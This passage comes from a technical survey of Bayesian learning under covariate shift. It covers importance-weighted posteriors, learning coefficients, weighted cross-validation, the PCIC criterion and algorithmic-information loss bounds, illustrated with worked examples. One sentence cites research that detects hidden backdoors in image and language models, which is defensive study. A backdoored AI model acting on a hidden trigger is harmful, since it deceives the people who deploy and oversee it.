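One example is the model y = a²x + noise, with standard normal noise and a uniform prior on a between 0 and 1. The true mean is 1 at x = 1 and −½ at x = 2, which no value of a can reproduce. If both inputs are equally common in training, the best value is a = 0, the loss rises like a⁴ from there, and the learning coefficient λ is 1/4. If 80% of test inputs are x = 1, the importance weights are 1.6 for x = 1 and 0.4 for x = 2. The weighted loss is smallest at a² = 0.375 and is approximately quadratic near that point, so λ = 1/2. Weighting therefore doubles λ and lowers the limiting test loss by 0.11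 nats.

Weighting can also enlarge the optimal set. In the earlier regression with two slopes, tested only on inputs that vary x1, full weighting counts half the training examples twice and ignores the rest. The optimal set expands from a point to a line, and λ falls from 1 to 1/2. The standard formula with this weighted λ gives a test error of 1/(2n), but the actual error stays at about 1/n because counting examples twice adds no information.

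The formula fails because the weighted free energy no longer measures prediction. Once one raises a probability to a power other than 1, the results for the possible labels generally stop adding up to 1. *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification* (2021) makes this point about loss-based posteriors in general: the exponential of a loss need not be a likelihood for any probability model. Writing ⟨·⟩ for an average over the weighted posterior, one more example changes the free energy by

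−log⟨p(y|x,w)^ρ⟩

whereas its contribution to the weighted log loss of the predictive distribution is

−ρ · log⟨p(y|x,w)⟩

The increase in free energy equals the weighted log loss when ρ = 1. Suppose that ρ = 5 and the posterior is split equally between a parameter that gives the label probability 0.9 and one that gives it 0.1. The free energy then rises by 1.2 nats, while the weighted log loss is 3.5 nats.

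Expanding both logarithms to second order shows what a corrected law would look like when the model contains the truth. If the weighted free energy grows like λw·log n, where λw is the coefficient of the weighted loss, then

G1(n) ≈ λw/n + ½ · E0[ρ(ρ − 1) · V]

V is the variance of log p(y|x,w) over the weighted posterior at a new example, averaged over training sets. With unequal weights, the second term is usually of the same order as the first. In the two-slope example, each term is 1/(2n), which gives the correct total of 1/n.

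The product model y = a·b·x with true slope 0 shows the effect when the truth is at a singularity. The inputs have absolute value ½ or 2½, in the same training and test proportions as before.

| Training inputs | τ | λ of the loss used in training | Leading error on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| from q1 | no weights needed | 1/2 | 0.50/n |
| from q0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2.00/n |
| from q0 | ½ | 1/2 | 2.24/n |
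| from q0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2.45/n |

All four have the same λ, but the error under full weighting is almost five times λ/n. Replacing n with the effective sample size, 0.30n, gives 1.64/n. This is still a third too low because the largest weights fall on the inputs where errors increase the loss most.

A rigorous version would need to derive the free energy expansion for the weighted loss, prove that n times the expected error converges, and find the limit of the variance term. A finite M makes the expansion plausible, since it keeps the variance of the weighted loss proportional to its mean wherever the unweighted loss has that property under q1. The variance term is harder because λ does not determine it. There seems to be no published proof of the full formula for singular models. Iba and Yano's proof uses the λ of the weighted loss, but their theorem is about how accurate an estimate of the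 error is, not how large the error is.

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* has the closest result on the size of the excess loss. For any loss whose random variation shrinks in proportion to its mean, the paper bounds the posterior average of the excess loss by a constant times (λ log n)/n, plus smaller terms. A log loss multiplied by a bounded ratio can meet this condition, so the bound could cover weighted training, although the paper does not discuss covariate shift.

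The bound has an extra factor of log n and applies to the average parameter, not the averaged prediction. It also requires the posterior to give the data less influence than Bayes' rule does. For regression with standard normal noise and predictions between −1 and 1, the paper's constants limit that influence to less than a ninth of the usual amount, and large weights would lower the limit further.

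### Inputs missing from the training data

Importance weights only rescale the loss on training examples, so they can't account for test inputs outside the range of the training data. If 30% of autumn apples are larger than any apple in training, weighted training can at best reproduce the loss on the other 70%. In the two-feature example, every training input has a density ratio of zero, so the weighted posterior at τ = 1 is the same as the prior.

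Very rare inputs can cause the same failure without warning. Suppose one type of input makes up 0.1% of the training distribution and half of the test distribution, so that its ratio is 500. With 500 training examples, the large-n formula gives an effective sample size of 2. But about 61% of training sets contain no input of this type, so their weights are all equal and the sample formula gives an effective size of 500.

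With their optimal-transport definitions of the two shifts, Chen and Xia bound the test error without using a density ratio:

test error ≤ training error + A·(distance between inputs) + B·(difference between labels at matched inputs)

A is the largest rate at which the prediction changes with the input, multiplied by the largest rate at which the loss changes with the prediction. B is the largest rate at which the loss changes with the label. Estimating the last term requires labelled test data.

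They tested it by predicting the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state. They trained a small network on the largest of 180 enzyme families and tested the network on the other 179. Across those families, the test errors closely followed the estimated bounds and were mostly slightly below them.

When several parameters fit the training data equally well, the bound cannot identify the right one. In the two-feature example with absolute error, the true weights (1, 0) and the wrong weights (0, 1) both have a bound of 3.8, but their test errors are 0.80 and 2.02.

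### Networks that fit their training data exactly

Importance weights change how a model trades off errors between training examples, but a network that can fit every example doesn't have to make that trade-off. A parameter that minimizes the loss on each training example also minimizes the weighted sum for any positive weights. In a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples, gradient descent from zero converges to the same solution with or without weights, fitting the data exactly, because every step is a linear combination of the training inputs. Ge and colleagues cite a proof by Zhai and co-workers that a broad family of reweighting methods gives no advantage in such models once the training error is zero.

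Weights can still change the order in which a network learns. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With the ordinary loss, the network separated the common classes by step 40 but did not distinguish the rare ones from each other until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it made similar progress on all four classes by step 70.

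They explain this with a simplified model in which the last layer's inputs are free parameters. The time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the label matrix, and distinctions between common classes are about √10 times stronger than those between rare classes. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency equalize the learning times, but the weighted and unweighted models reach the same final predictions. These were class weights, not density ratios, but the argument about exact fits applies to both.

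Two other recent papers report similar findings. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into two classes and found that weights affected the predictions early in training, but lost their effect after enough passes through the data. It also argues that weighting should work better with more regularization, meaning a stronger penalty on complex solutions. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) recounts earlier findings that larger models respond less to weights, then studies retraining only the last layer of a network. That layer has about as many parameters as there are examples, so weights can still matter.

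Importance weights still have some effect on a Bayesian posterior with a fixed noise level. For normal noise, multiplying an example's log likelihood by its importance weight ρ is equivalent to dividing its noise variance by ρ. Suppose a linear model has one parameter with a standard normal prior, and the only training example has input 1 and label 1. If the noise variance is 1, raising ρ from 1 to 5 moves the posterior mean from 0.50 to 0.83. If the variance is 0.01, it moves the mean only from 0.990 to 0.998. Importance weights have less effect the closer the model is to fitting each label exactly.

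## Estimating loss on the test distribution from training data

Choosing τ, a prior or a model requires estimating the test loss, but under covariate shift labels are usually available only from the training distribution.

### What WAIC measures under a shift

WAIC is the training loss plus a variance term computed from the same training examples. Neither term involves q1, so WAIC has the same value for every test distribution. It is a good estimate of the loss on new examples from q0, but a low value gives no information about the loss on q1.

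For example, in the earlier two-feature regression, WAIC tends to 1.42 nats (the entropy of the labels) under every prior in the table, while the test loss ranges from 1.42 to 3.58 nats.

Computing the posterior variance at unlabelled test inputs helps only sometimes. When both weights have a prior standard deviation of 1, the posterior variance of the predicted mean is 2 at the test input and almost zero at the training inputs, which is a clear warning. When the standard deviations are 0.1 and 1, the variance at the test input is only 0.04, although the test error is five times as large.

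Ordinary cross-validation has the same limitation, because it scores each model on held-out training examples. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) warns that settings chosen this way can make a model overconfident on shifted data. The benchmark still tunes every method only on data from the training distribution, because practitioners have no other data before deployment.

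### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, correct this by weighting each held-out loss by the density ratio:

IWCV = (1/n) · Σ ρ(xi) · (loss on example i of the model trained without it)

This estimate is unbiased. The model trained without example i is independent of that example, so we can hold the model fixed and average over xi and yi. The factor ρ(xi) turns the average over q0 into an average over q1, and the label has the same distribution given the input under both. The expected value of each term, and so of their average, is therefore the test loss after training on n − 1 examples.

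The argument doesn't depend on the model, the loss or the training method. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that it applies to neural networks and normal mixtures, citing Watanabe's work on such models. The result doesn't involve a learning coefficient and is exact at every n, but it requires that ρ is known and that q0 covers every input q1 can produce.

They tested the method by fitting a line to 150 noisy samples of a sinc curve. The training inputs came from N(1, 0.5²) and the test inputs from N(2, 0.25²), so the density ratio reaches about 29 and the effective sample size is only about 10. They chose τ from 0, 0.1, ..., 1 by 10-fold cross-validation, both weighted and ordinary, and repeated this 1,000 times. The mean squared test error was 0.077 with weighted cross-validation and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation. Choosing τ by the actual test error would have given 0.069, of which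 0.0625 is label noise. Estimating the two input densities from data made the results only slightly worse.

The method has two drawbacks, the first of which is variance. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, the variance of one weighted loss can be almost as large as the average of ρ² under q0, which was 72 billion in the ten-dimensional regression of the previous section.

Leaving out one example at a time also takes a lot of computation, since it means training n models for every candidate τ. For Bayesian models, one can instead reweight samples from a single posterior, but Watanabe notes in the 2024 review that this can be unstable when one example is very influential. Importance weights make the instability worse. Removing an example with ρ = 5 from a fully weighted posterior means multiplying each sample's weight by 1/p⁵, where p is the probability that sample gives to the label.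 If p = 0.1, the weight is multiplied by 100,000, compared with 10 for an unweighted example.

### The posterior covariance information criterion

PCIC needs only one set of posterior samples and no retraining. Iba and Yano designed it for cases where one loss determines the posterior and another measures the predictions. With ⟨·⟩ again standing for the average over the weighted posterior, the quantity to estimate is

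average over new examples (x, y) from the training distribution of −ρ(x) · log⟨p(y|x,w)⟩

Because of the factor ρ, this equals the log loss on test data, which is G1(n) plus the entropy of the test labels.

Let si(w) be the term that example i contributes to the logarithm of the posterior. The criterion is

PCIC = −(1/n) · Σ ρ(xi) · log⟨p(yi|xi,w)⟩ + (1/n) · Σ ρ(xi) · Cov[log p(yi|xi,w), si(w)]

where the covariance is over the posterior. The first sum is the weighted training loss. It is too low on average, because the posterior has already adapted to these labels, and the second sum corrects for this.

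In an ordinary posterior without weights, si(w) is log p(yi|xi,w) and every ρ is 1. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so PCIC becomes WAIC. For covariate shift, si(w) is ρ(xi)^τ · log p(yi|xi,w), which gives

PCIC = −(1/n) · Σ ρ(xi) · log⟨p(yi|xi,w)⟩ + (1/n) · Σ ρ(xi)^(1+τ) · Var[log p(yi|xi,w)]

The exponent is 1 + τ because the example's weight in the test loss, ρ, is multiplied by ρ^τ, which reflects how strongly the example pulled the posterior towards its own label.

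A regression with one slope, y = t·x + noise, shows the size of the correction. The inputs are the earlier ones, with absolute value ½ (where the ratio is 3/7) or 2½ (where it is 5). With 100 examples, WAIC's correction is about 0.010 nats, while PCIC's is 0.040 nats at τ = 0 and 0.049 at τ = 1. For both values of τ, PCIC's correction equals, to leading order, the amount by which the weighted training loss falls below the test loss.

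Iba and Yano prove that the expected value of PCIC differs from the expected test loss by less than order 1/n, in both regular and singular models:

E[test loss] − E[PCIC] = o(1/n)

The theorem is useful only at this precision, because the correction is itself of order 1/n. As with WAIC, the user doesn't need to know the learning coefficient.

### Why the correction is a covariance

One explanation starts from cross-validation. If we multiply si(w) by a number c, the posterior average of any quantity A(w) changes with c at the rate Cov[A, si]. Removing example i means lowering c from 1 to 0, so to first order the average changes by −Cov[A, si]. *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Arbitrary Loss Functions* (Iba and Yano, 2022) uses this to show that its criterion approximates leave-one-out cross-validation without retraining.

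The approximation is linear, so it is inaccurate when a single example has a large share of the total weight. If one example supplies half the information about a slope, removing that example quadruples its squared residual, but under the linear approximation the squared residual only doubles.

In the proof for singular models, random noise in the training data shifts the posterior and also affects the weighted training loss. In Watanabe's coordinates, both kinds of noise become approximately normal random functions near the optimal set, and they are correlated because they come from the same examples. The gap between training and test loss depends on the average product of the noise in the weighted training loss and a posterior average shifted by the other noise.

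Stein's identity evaluates such products. If N1 and N2 are jointly normal and F is a differentiable function,

Cov[F(N1), N2] = Cov[N1, N2] · E[F′(N1)]

Here F is the posterior average, and its derivative with respect to the noise is a posterior covariance. Multiplying this covariance by the correlation of the two noises and summing over the examples gives the correction in PCIC. In WAIC, the two noises are the same.

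### What the theorem requires

The appendix to the PCIC paper lists eight conditions, labelled C1 to C8:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | The same parameters minimize the loss used in training and the loss used in evaluation |
| C2 | After Hironaka's change of coordinates, both average losses have the same exponents |
| C3 | Both losses have relatively finite variance |
| C4, C8 | Certain high moments of the log-likelihood ratios and their coefficients stay bounded |
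| C5 | The weights have a finite upper bound and a lower bound above zero |
| C6, C7 | Averages over the examples converge uniformly, and the two noises converge jointly to a normal random function |

C1 is the most restrictive condition. Iba and Yano write that weighted inference satisfies it whenever the weights do not depend on the parameter. C1 does hold at τ = 1, and it holds for every τ if the model contains the truth and the weights are positive. If the model is wrong, C1 can fail at any τ ≠ 1, as in the sinc example of the previous section, where the best line depends on τ.

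C1 is unnecessary for a regular model. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss at its minimum, and let C be the covariance between the gradients of the two losses there. The expected gap is trace(H⁻¹·C)/n, and the posterior covariances in PCIC add up to the same value for large n. If the model is singular, H has no inverse and this argument fails. Singular models that are wrong and have τ below 1 therefore have no guarantee, although these are the models for which one would most want to choose τ.

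C5 rules out unbounded density ratios. It also rules out ratios that come arbitrarily close to zero, which normal input distributions often produce. The proof uses the lower bound on the ratio only to control a remainder, so a weaker condition might be possible.

### Two experiments with a sinc curve

Iba and Yano tested PCIC on the sinc regression of the previous section, with 50 test points and a known ratio ρ.

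The first model was the straight line, with standard normal priors on its intercept and slope. Across 200 values of τ from 0.01 to 2, PCIC stayed close to the average log loss on the test points, but WAIC did not. A magnified plot showed the expected trade-off, with PCIC lowest at an intermediate τ.

The limits for large n explain the difference. WAIC here uses the weighted posterior but scores it with the unweighted likelihood.

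| τ | Limit of WAIC, in nats | Limit of PCIC and of the test loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.55 | 1.09 |
| ½ | 8.8 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 0.09 |

As τ rises, the line fits the test inputs better and the training inputs worse. Choosing τ by WAIC would therefore lead to no weighting, which would add 1.00 nats to the loss on the test distribution.

The second model had four parameters, each with a standard normal prior:

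f(x) = θ1 · ReLU(θ2 + θ3·x) + θ4

The model is singular because θ1 = 0 leaves θ2 and θ3 with no effect. The plotted posteriors were visibly far from normal. Each posterior was sampled with a million steps of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard random-walk method. Leave-one-out cross-validation would have required 50 such runs for each τ. Choosing among τ = 0, ½ and 1 by PCIC gave mean and median test losses very close to the best achievable, much closer than choosing by WAIC.

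Neither experiment satisfies all the conditions of the theorem. Both models are wrong, so C1 fails for τ below 1, and ρ comes arbitrarily close to zero in the tails of the training distribution. The ReLU function has a kink, so it is not analytic, as the theorem assumes the model to be. The good results suggest that PCIC works under broader conditions than the theorem guarantees, at least when the shift is mild.

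This shift is mild. The test inputs lie well inside the training range, and ρ never exceeds about 3.8. If we instead train on inputs from N(0.5, 0.3²) and test on inputs from N(0, 1), the training inputs cover only a narrow part of the test range. Then ρ is unbounded and the average of ρ² is infinite. The expected value of PCIC's correction is also infinite for any τ above about 0.1.

A sample of 50 training inputs from the narrow distribution would typically span about −0.2 to 1.2, and 55% of test inputs would lie outside that range. A line fitted without weights to a large sample from the narrow distribution has an average excess loss of 13 nats on the test inputs, compared with 1.5 for the best line. Most of this loss occurs where there are no training examples to reweight, so PCIC would typically be far too low as an estimate of the test loss.

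A third experiment applied PCIC to causal inference, where each weight is the inverse of the probability that a person received a particular treatment. For a linear regression with 50 people and six treatments, PCIC and its correction term nearly matched an existing criterion that requires a separate analytical calculation for each model.

### What an unbiased estimate leaves open

Averaged over training sets, cross-validation is unbiased and PCIC is approximately unbiased, but either estimate can be far off for a single training set. The earlier example's rare input type makes up 0.1% of the training distribution and half of the test distribution. If a fixed model has an excess loss of 2 nats on this type and none on common inputs, its test excess loss is 1 nat. With 500 held-out examples, each rare one adds 2 nats to the weighted average. The estimate has a mean of exactly 1 nat, but it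 is 0 in 61% of samples, 2 in 30% and at least 4 in the other 9%.

The ratio here lies between 0.5 and 500, so it satisfies C5. But the theorem for PCIC is useful only when n is large enough for the rare type to appear reliably, which takes several thousand examples.

By a rough calculation, the random error of PCIC at τ = 1 is nearly 0.2 nats even in the mild sinc experiment, whereas the test losses at τ = ½ and τ = 1 differ by only 0.04 nats. Much of the random error is the same at both values of τ and cancels when they are compared, so PCIC can rank values of τ better than it estimates the loss itself.

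If the training data never cover the test inputs, the estimate fails completely. In the two-feature regression, every training example has ρ = 0, so PCIC is 0 for every model and prior. A simple check is the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0 here. This check doesn't work with ratio estimators that force the average weight to equal 1, like the 2008 method described in the previous section.

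PCIC can estimate the test loss accurately even when that loss is large. At τ = 0 in the sinc example, it correctly approaches 1.09 nats. Lowering the loss requires a different fit, which PCIC can select only if it is among the candidates.

### Extensions for difficult density ratios

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reduces the variance of weighted cross-validation by computing the density ratio from a network's internal features instead of its raw inputs. The method trains a small classifier to distinguish training features from test features and converts its output into a ratio. Networks built for domain adaptation tend to make the two sets of features similar, so the ratios are less extreme and the two distributions are more likely to overlap.

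The estimate is unbiased if the labels depend on the features in the same way in training and at test, but covariate shift in the raw inputs does not guarantee this. Suppose a network for the two-feature regression keeps only x2 and predicts y = x2. In training x2 is 1 or −1, and at test it is always −1, so the ratio is 0 when x2 = 1 and 2 when x2 = −1, and the training data appear to cover the test distribution. The weighted estimate of the excess loss is zero, but the true value is 2 nats, because the other feature, which determines y, has the opposite sign from x2 at test.

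*High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria* (Cao, Imori and Ing, 2025) studies linear regressions that may have far more variables than examples. The method adds one variable at a time, using weights min(ρ(x), b), where the cap b rises with n. The criterion multiplies the weighted squared error by a penalty that increases with the number of variables, and its lowest value determines where to stop. Cao, Imori and Ing prove that the test error then reaches the best rate available to the stepwise method, even if the linear model is wrong. They assume that the average of ρ^q over test inputs is finite for some q > 0, which is weaker than assuming that ρ is bounded.

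The guarantee is weak when q is very small. For a shift like the swapped sinc example, q must be below about 0.1, and the guaranteed error shrinks no faster than n^(−0.18). At that rate, halving the error would take about 47 times as much data. The theory also requires the variables' covariance matrix to be invertible under the test distribution, so it does not extend to singular models.

The 2022 paper by Iba and Yano allows any measure of error, such as the misclassification rate, in place of log loss. It also estimates the average loss of a single parameter drawn from the posterior, which is closer to deploying one trained network. The paper gives a formula for weighted examples, but its main theorem assumes that new data come from the training distribution. It also finds that a bias can remain when the prior is as influential as the data, though adding 1/n of the log prior to each si(w)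 removes it in the example studied.

*Variational Gaussian Approximation in Replica Analysis of Parametric Models* (2025) derives PCIC using methods from statistical physics. The criterion is the first term of a series for the gap between training and test loss. The paper found no useful bound on the later terms, which matter most when individual examples have large weights.

### Posterior covariances in large networks

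For a neural network, the main obstacle is sampling the posterior. Okuno and Yano (2021), in *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, approximated WAIC's variance term for networks with more than a thousand parameters, using a sampler that needs only first derivatives. They did not consider test data drawn from a different distribution than the training data.

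*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) computes similar quantities at a much larger scale, applying its method to a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. It estimates the posterior covariance between the loss on a training example and the loss on another example by sampling parameters near one set of trained weights. This covariance predicts how the second loss would change if the training example counted slightly more. It does not estimate the second loss itself, which would require a label.

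PCIC's correction needs only the variance of each training loss, so computing it would be feasible at this scale. Its accuracy is less certain. Kreer and colleagues warn that the sampler may be systematically biased in singular models, and that there is no rigorous way to choose how close the samples should stay to the trained weights.

Covariances can still reveal test inputs whose outputs the training data do not determine. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) perturbs the weights and measures how the loss on a new input correlates with the losses on a small trusted set, using the network's own prediction as the label. A weak correlation suggests that the network is processing the new input differently from the trusted ones. The method detected hidden backdoors in image and language models, and the paper reports preliminary evidence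 that it also detects inputs from outside the training distribution.

In the two-feature regression with prior standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, the posterior variance at the test input was too small to serve as a warning. But after 10,000 examples, the correlation between the predicted means at a training input and at the test input is only about 0.05 in absolute value, which shows that the training data barely constrain the test prediction. With standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the correlation is equally weak, but the prediction is almost exactly right.

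## An error bound that does not assume a fixed input distribution

The guarantees so far depend on how the training and test inputs are related, for example through a bounded density ratio. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) proves a bound that holds for any sequence of inputs, even one whose distribution changes halfway through. But the bound limits only the total loss over the sequence, and it assumes that the learner sees the correct label after each prediction.

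In the title, SLT stands for singular learning theory and AIT for algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. The proof method comes from AIT.

### The total loss on a sequence

Suppose the learner predicts the first label, sees it, updates the posterior, predicts the second label, and so on. As before, the loss on example n+1 is F(n+1) − F(n), whatever the input. Adding up the first N of these differences, with F(0) = 0, gives

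total log loss on N examples = F(N)

This is exact, and no input distribution appears in it. F(N) is the negative logarithm of an integral, over the parameters, of the prior times the probabilities of all N labels. That product does not depend on the order of the examples, so the total loss doesn't either. A learner that sees 500 early apples and then 500 autumn apples ends with the same total loss as one that sees the same 1,000 apples shuffled.

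Any lower bound on the integral therefore gives an upper bound on the total loss, whatever the inputs are. Bushnaq finds a lower bound by restricting the integral to parameters that predict nearly as well as some good reference.

### A mixture of programs

The argument is simplest when programs take the place of parameters. Bayesian learning over programs is known as Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964. In Bushnaq's version, each label is 0 or 1, and every program is T bits long, reads an input x and outputs the probability that the label is 1. The prior gives all 2^T programs the same weight.

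Suppose the shortest program for the true labelling rule has C bits, with C at most T. Any program that starts with those C bits computes the same rule, because the computer ignores the bits that follow. At least 2^(T−C) programs therefore compute the true rule, so its prior probability is at least 2^(−C). Rules with short programs thus get more weight, even though every program has the same prior probability.

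Now keep only these programs. The mixture gives the whole sequence of labels at least 2^(−C) times the probability that the true rule gives it, and taking minus the logarithm of both sides yields

total log loss ≤ (total log loss of the true rule) + C · log 2

The first term on the right, averaged over the labels, is their entropy given the inputs. If the rule takes 100 bits, the excess is at most 69 nats, whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. If the rule also has no noise, the mixture gives the correct label a probability of ½ or less on at most 100 examples.

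Full Solomonoff induction puts no limit on the length or running time of the programs, and no computer can carry it out. Bushnaq also proves a version for programs with limited time and memory. The true rule may be too slow to compute within these limits, so the bound compares the mixture with any program that stays within them. The mixture's total loss is at most that program's loss plus its length. Switching to a different universal computer adds at most the length of a simulator, provided the new computer has enough extra time and memory to run it.

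*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general form of the argument. For any countable set of predictors and any sequence, even one chosen by an adversary, the mixture's total loss exceeds each predictor's by at most log(1/weight), where the weight is that predictor's prior probability.

How much this guarantees depends on the prior. One of their examples concerns functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. After seeing f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, most people would guess f(x) = x, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 modulo 19 also fits these values and gives f(0) = 9. Under a uniform prior over all 19^19 functions, log(1/weight) is 55.9 nats for every function. Guessing at random on all 19 inputs gives the same loss, so the bound guarantees nothing better than random guessing. If half of the prior weight is instead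 split equally among the 361 linear functions, the bound for f(x) = x falls to 6.6 nats.

### The same argument for a neural network

A network's weights are real numbers, so any single setting has prior probability zero, and we have to keep a region instead. Choose a reference parameter w* and a tolerance ε, and let Wε contain every w for which

|log p(y|x,w) − log p(y|x,w*)| ≤ ε for every possible input x and both labels y

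Let P(Wε) be the prior probability of this region. Bushnaq uses a uniform prior over a cube, so P(Wε) is the volume of the region divided by the volume of the cube, but the proof works for other priors too.

Each parameter in Wε gives each label at least e^(−ε) times the probability that w* gives it. Over N examples, it therefore gives the label sequence at least e^(−Nε) times the probability under w*. Restricting the integral to Wε yields

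∫ φ(w) · p(y1|x1,w) · … · p(yN|xN,w) dw ≥ P(Wε) · e^(−Nε) · p(y1|x1,w*) · … · p(yN|xN,w*)

and minus the logarithm of both sides is the bound:

total log loss ≤ (total log loss of w*) + Nε + log(1/P(Wε))

The last term is a description length, the number of nats needed to specify the reference network's behavior to within ε. A smaller ε reduces the added loss per example but increases the description length, and we can choose the ε that minimizes the sum. The bound holds for every N, every reference network and every sequence of labels. It does not require the model to contain the truth or to be analytic.

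The proof uses the tolerance only at inputs that occur. Bushnaq points out that the definition of Wε can therefore exclude inputs that will never arise, such as images above a certain brightness. This may enlarge the region and tighten the bound.

For logistic regression with one weight and 10,000 examples, the bound can be about three times the actual expected excess loss. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), the inputs are 1 or −1 in any order, the true w is 0, and the prior on w is uniform between −1 and 1. With the true w as the reference, Wε contains the weights up to about 2ε in absolute value, so P(Wε) is about 2ε. The excess loss is then at most Nε + log(1/(2ε)). This bound is lowest at ε = 1/N, where it is 9.5 nats for 10,000 examples, compared with an actual expected excess of 3.2 nats.

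### Worst-case and average volumes

Wε has a stricter membership condition than the region whose volume V(ε) defines the learning coefficient λ, because a parameter must match the reference at every input, not just on average under q0. The tolerance in Wε also applies to log probabilities instead of divergences.

For noisy labels, the divergence near the truth is proportional to the square of the difference in log probability. A tolerance of ε in log probability therefore corresponds to a divergence of order ε², so P(Wε) shrinks with exponent 2λ instead of λ. In the logistic regression, the share of weights with divergence below ε is about √(8ε), so λ is 1/2 and P(Wε) shrinks in proportion to ε. The bound therefore grows like log N, while the actual excess grows like ½ log N. Labels without noise are an exception, because their divergence is itself a difference in log probability.

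Averaging over the labels removes the factor of two. If w* gives the true label probabilities and A is any region with positive prior probability P(A), then

expected total excess loss ≤ log(1/P(A)) + (sum over the N inputs of the average divergence in A)

To prove this, we again restrict the integral to A. Because the logarithm is concave, the negative log of the average likelihood over A is at most the average negative log likelihood over A. *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners* (2015) similarly compares a Bayesian learner with an arbitrary distribution over parameters to derive bounds that grow logarithmically with the number of examples.

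If A is the set of parameters whose divergence is at most δ at every input, the right side is at most log(1/P(A)) + Nδ. For the logistic regression, this bound is 4.4 nats instead of 9.5. Unlike Bushnaq's version, it also covers normal noise. When two parameters predict different means under normal noise, the difference between the log probabilities they assign to a label grows without limit as the label moves away from both means, so Wε would contain only parameters that make exactly the same predictions as the reference.

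Bushnaq asks whether log(1/P(Wε)) grows like λ′·log(1/ε) for small ε, where λ′ is a number analogous to λ. If the set of possible inputs is finite, the answer follows from the earlier comparison rule for learning coefficients, because the largest divergence over the inputs is at least the average and at most the average times the number of inputs. The worst-case volume therefore has the same exponent as an average over all possible inputs. This exponent, λ_all, is the ordinary learning coefficient for a training distribution that includes every possible input. When the labels are noisy and the reference is the truth, λ′ is 2·λ_all.

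The exponent λ_all is never smaller than λ0, the coefficient under the actual training distribution. Agreement at every input implies agreement on average, so the worst-case region is no larger than the average-case region. The revised text of *From SLT to AIT* likewise says that log(1/P(Wε)) should be at least as large as log(1/V(ε)), whereas an earlier version had the inequality reversed.

In the earlier model that outputs a² at the training input and a at the test input, λ0 is 1/4 and λ_all is 1/2. In the earlier regression with ten weights, where halving the typical test loss would have taken about 2^1,024 times as much training data, λ0 is about 4.5 and λ_all is 5. The test error after training can therefore be enormous even when λ_all is only slightly larger than λ0. This is possible because the bound assumes that labelled examples at the test input will become available, and a few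 of them would determine the first weight directly.

The constants also matter. Some border pixels are dark in every MNIST training image, so the training data do not constrain the first-layer weights attached to them. If noisy test images required 100 of these weights to lie within 0.1 of zero, that condition alone would add about 250 nats to the description length under standard normal priors.

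### Errors right after the shift

The bound limits the sum of the losses but does not restrict when they occur. A network could predict almost perfectly for a million training examples and then incur nearly all of its excess loss on the first inputs after a shift, without exceeding the limit.

Researchers already knew of this limitation in Solomonoff induction. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, explain that nothing useful can be said about how accurate such a general predictor is at any particular time. They bound the future loss instead. After l examples, the expected future excess is, up to a constant, at most the length of the shortest program for the true rule given the data so far, plus the length of a program that outputs l.

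The new bound on future losses can be much smaller than the original bound on total loss. If every observation is the same random 512-by-512 color image, the original bound is about 6.3 million bits. Once the learner has seen the image, the new bound is a small constant.

A Bayesian network has a counterpart. After training, the posterior plays the role of the prior for the examples that follow, so the expected excess on the next k examples is at most

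log(1/(posterior probability of A)) + kδ

where A contains the parameters whose divergence is at most δ at each of those k inputs. Training reduces this bound only if it makes A more probable. In the two-feature regression it does not, because the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution, N(0, 2).

Suppose that correct labels now start to arrive at the test input (1, −1). The true difference is 1, and each label equals this difference plus standard normal noise. The total expected excess loss on the first k test examples is

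½ · [log(1 + 2k) − k/(1 + 2k)]

The logarithm comes from the spread of the prior, which makes the k labels jointly more variable than the noise alone would. The other term combines the effect of this wider prediction with the penalty for centering the prior on 0 instead of 1.

| Test examples | Total excess with labels, in nats | Excess on the last example | Total excess without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
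| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.049 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.0050 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.0005 | 383 |

The first prediction after the shift has an excess loss of 0.38 nats, with or without labels. With labels, the excess loss falls to 0.22 nats on the second prediction and then roughly as 1/(2k) on later examples. Without labels, the posterior doesn't change, so every prediction has the same excess loss as the first. For 100 labeled examples, the bound above is 3.6 nats at δ = 0.005, and the actual total is 2.4 nats. Neither number depends on the amount of earlier training.

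The excess loss is much larger when the prior favors the wrong feature. With prior standard deviations of 0.1 for w1 and 1 for w2, the first test prediction has an excess of 1.89 nats. The total excess reaches about 40 nats after 100 labelled test examples and 50 after 1,000, then hardly rises. The true w1 is ten standard deviations from the center of its prior, where a normal density is e^(−50) times its peak value. Overcoming the prior therefore adds roughly 50 nats of loss, all of it during testing. Without test labels, the excess loss would be 189 nats after 100 predictions and would keep growing at the same rate.

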